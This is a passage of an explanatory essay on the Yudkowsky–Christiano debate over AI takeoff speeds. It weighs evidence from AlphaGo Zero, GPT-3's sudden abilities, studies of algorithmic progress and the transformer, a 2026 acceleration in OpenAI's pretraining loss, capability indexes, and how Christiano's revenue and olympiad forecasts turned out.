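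Both sides appeal to Go again. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to beyond the best, with less than a threefold increase in computing power. But the field took years to cross the human range, and the strongest version used a larger network and far more training. One critic estimated that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power when developers choose the best design for each budget. On that estimate, a company with a very large computing cluster could use the new method to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming graphics card. Byrnes grants that weaker versions will exist, but thinks they will do nothing new until the work is almost finished.

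## Sudden abilities and gradual trends in language models

GPT-3 is harder to classify than AlphaGo because no single game measures a language model's ability. OpenAI released it in 2020, a year after GPT-2. It had nearly the same design but more than a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Yudkowsky thought that many abilities had arrived at once. Matthew Barnett, who studies trends in AI, replied in the comments on the 2021 debate that GPT-3's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, had stayed near the trend from earlier models.

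### GPT-3 and the choice of measure

A language model gives a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. Loss and perplexity measure how much probability it gave to the tokens that really did come next. If it gave them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as someone guessing among 20 equally likely words. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 36 and GPT-3 about 20.

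Gwern replied to Barnett that perplexity did not predict which abilities would appear. Gwern argued that nobody could have worked out in advance that a model would be a toy at one perplexity score and useful at a slightly lower one. Gwern also considered it news that the trend had continued at all, since many researchers had expected larger models to stop improving.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-3 support both men. The company trained eight versions of different sizes. Loss fell smoothly as size increased, but performance on addition jumped between the two largest versions. The second-largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions only about half the time and three-digit ones less than 10% of the time. The full model, with 175 billion, solved nearly all the two-digit additions and 80% of the three-digit ones.

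Part of the contrast comes from marking answers as either right or wrong. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model must get every step right. If its accuracy per step rises from 60% to 80%, its success rate on whole problems rises from 0.6% to 11%. At 95% accuracy per step, it solves 60% of problems. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score on whole problems stays low and then rises sharply. The jump is still real in practice, because someone who needs the whole answer has no use for a model that gets only eight of the ten steps right.

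*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* extends the comparison with chimpanzees to model size. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but the second increase had a far greater effect. Multiplying a model's parameters by a hundred might likewise bring a modest improvement most times and an enormous one once.

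Christiano offered to forecast revenue and benchmark scores instead of perplexity. Those measures suit his argument better because customers pay for abilities rather than low perplexity. A revenue forecast can also be proven wrong publicly, unlike a trend that somebody picks out afterwards.

### How much came from the transformer

Whether abilities appeared suddenly or gradually, the methods behind them might have improved in many small steps or a few large ones. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a newer method needs to reach the same performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted statistical models to more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.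 Over eleven years, that range compounds to methods becoming between about 700 times as efficient (halving every 14 months) and almost 90 million times as efficient (halving every 5 months).

A curve fitted to published results gives the total gain but shows little about where it came from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain estimated in the earlier study by training small models with individual innovations removed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain altogether. They estimated from other published work that further innovations added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

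Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain by training models at several scales. The transformer, the neural-network design behind GPT-3, was published by Google researchers in 2017 and replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones, whereas a transformer can use every earlier token directly. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power, but most of the other innovations showed little such effect. Extrapolating to large models, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the transformer. Since the smaller changes contribute less than 100-fold, changes that depend on scale must contribute at least about 70-fold.

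The dependence on scale follows from how quickly each design's loss falls. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove is *A*/*C*ᵃ for a transformer trained with computing power *C*, and *B*/*C*ᵇ for an LSTM, with *a* larger than *b*. Setting the two losses equal gives the number of times more computing power the LSTM needs:

$$\text{advantage} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,a/b-1}$$

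If, for illustration, *a* were 1.25 times *b*, every tenfold increase in computing power would multiply the advantage by about 1.8. A transformer that started out 5 times as efficient would be about 280 times as efficient after a ten-million-fold increase, roughly how much training runs grew in a decade.

Better scaling rules, which tell developers how to divide computing power between a larger model and more text, brought another gain of this kind. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The old rule's recommendations move further from the best choice as computing budgets grow, so correcting them saves more computing power at larger scales.

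The transformer is therefore the best candidate for a secret sauce in recent AI history, and it counts against the claim that all large gains come from small ideas. But it did not make AI suddenly powerful in 2017. Google's researchers built it for machine translation, where it beat the previous best systems by a moderate margin, and they published the design for anyone to use. Most of its benefit came over the following years, as developers trained larger models. This is close to Christiano's pattern, in which a weak first version improves over a long time.

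The same finding supports one of Richard Ngo's reasons for doubting Christiano, which is that when computing power multiplies an insight's effect, the insight produces a larger jump the later it arrives. If researchers had first tried a transformer on the machines of 2023, they could have made most of those years' gains in a few training runs. Progress was gradual partly because someone found the idea while computers were still much less powerful. Christiano's argument therefore also depends on the claim that a crowded field would not have missed the idea for long.

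*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the reverse case, in which methods advance faster than computing power. Economists usually multiply the two, so making methods a hundred times better immediately makes AI a hundred times more capable. The paper describes an extreme alternative in which better methods help only if there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, after a sudden leap in methods, AI would improve only as fast as developers built more machines, as *Secret sauce for intelligence* also points out.

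Developers would also see only part of the transformer's total gain at any one time. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare new methods with those from a few months earlier, at about the scale they currently use. They would see a modest improvement each time, even though the 2023 method vastly outperforms the 2012 method when both use more compute than anyone had in 2012.

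### Progress since the transformer

Studies of progress after 2017 find smaller gains from several sources. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's published model design from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public collection of text and trained the combinations at small scale. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. The two gains were mostly independent of each other. Patel and Han caution that the main value of the model improvements was in making it possible to train with far more computing power without the process breaking down.

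Progress looks slower still when data and model size stay fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants try to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a target loss as fast as possible. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates algorithmic progress in that contest at about 1.6-fold a year.

How much smaller changes contributed is still disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the improvement in learning algorithms to the transformer and "another maybe 10×" since 2018. A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations. It lists many newer ones from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and credits one, the training method Muon, with about a twofold gain on its own. If the reply is right, the many small improvements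 in Christiano's account contributed more than the experiments found. Because all these experiments use small models, they may also miss changes that help only at the scale of the leading systems.

### The fall in loss in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models, adding new evidence to the argument about GPT-3. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text, so developers should track how well it predicts. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the loss from pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns only to predict. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms,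 as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40%, and the later model gave it 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lowers loss by 0.117, which would have taken a little over five years at the old rate. By AI Impacts' method, this is a jump of about four and a half years, which is large but well short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts found to be rare.

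We cannot determine the cause from the curve alone, because a new method, better data and a larger training run all lower loss, and OpenAI may have changed all of them together. Cotra and Denain consider several hypotheses, and Pachocki presents the curve as a measure of progress, not as the effect of one discovery. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) proposes many causes. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and used computing power it had not been able to exploit before.

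That explanation fits the data but isn't proven. It would mean that many small steps can produce a sharp break on a graph if a company releases them together, with no secret sauce involved. It also weakens Christiano's claim that a leading developer will already have used every easy gain, since OpenAI apparently left these unused for two years. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. METR found a milder acceleration in that curve, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was almost flat. This suggests delays at OpenAI rather than a discovery that transformed the whole field.

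Some of the break might also come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. The blog's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. The post also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Gwern had made the same argument about GPT-3 five years earlier. It still holds, because the curve shows when OpenAI's models became better predictors, but nobody could have used it to tell in advance that new mathematics would come at a score of 0.76.

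### Different measures break at different times

Loss also doesn't capture the effect of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Developers use this stage to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best such models overall.

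The date when AI progress sped up therefore depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems and gives them only five attempts to submit working code.

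| Measure | When progress sped up | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | 90% faster |
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | 40% faster |
| WeirdML index | No break found | None |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | About 7 times as fast |

The capability indexes don't show the break seen in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a METR research note suggests that models also differ in how well they use long answers, a skill that raises index scores but isn't measured by loss.

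Reasoning models are the strongest candidate for a large new insight since the transformer, but Epoch AI found that several changes came in the same few months: more reinforcement learning, more computing power spent on each answer, and written-out reasoning. These changes raised the rate of progress without an obvious jump in ability. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that the rate of progress about doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. If both accelerations came from the same kind of training, a major innovation gave OpenAI a temporary lead and then spread to Anthropic.

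### Two forecasts

Christiano's offer to forecast revenue produced one number that has since come due. In 2021 he tentatively put the value of the code-writing model Codex at under $10 million a year at first, doubling yearly after that. Five doublings give an upper limit for 2026:

$$\$10\text{ million} \times 2^5 = \$320\text{ million}$$

Coding tools passed that figure early. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its tool Claude Code alone was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, almost eight times the limit. The comparison is loose, because Christiano was estimating the value of one product line and newer systems have replaced the original Codex. Still, the industry went from $10 million to $2.5 billion in under five years, which is about eight doublings, or one about every seven months.

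Christiano badly underestimated the pace, but coding tools followed the sequence he expects, in which useful but limited tools earn substantial sums before much better ones arrive. Microsoft said in 2024 that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant first built on Codex, was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018.

The other forecast concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students with six problems worth seven points each. In February 2022 Christiano wrote down the question, which was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. He gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky had given it at least 16%. Christiano gave a probability of less than 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He counted problem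 6 as the hardest, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the time limits and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. Both failed problem 6, which was that year's hardest under Christiano's rule. In 2024, DeepMind's system had solved problem 6 but failed problem 3, the hardest that year under the same rule. The gold-medal scores favored Yudkowsky's prediction, but the systems still failed the hardest problem, as Christiano expected.

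Yudkowsky had given the gold medal at least twice the probability Christiano had, so the result at least doubles the odds that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster on this question. It is much weaker evidence for a secret sauce. DeepMind's 2024 system had already scored 28 points, one short of gold, although it needed up to three days for some problems. A year later, two competitors won gold with the same score in the same month. Yudkowsky can fairly point out that both winning systems were general-purpose language models, not programs built for mathematics, so training in reasoning had improved a broad range of skills together. But Christiano could have lost this bet just as easily if many small improvements had arrived faster than he expected.
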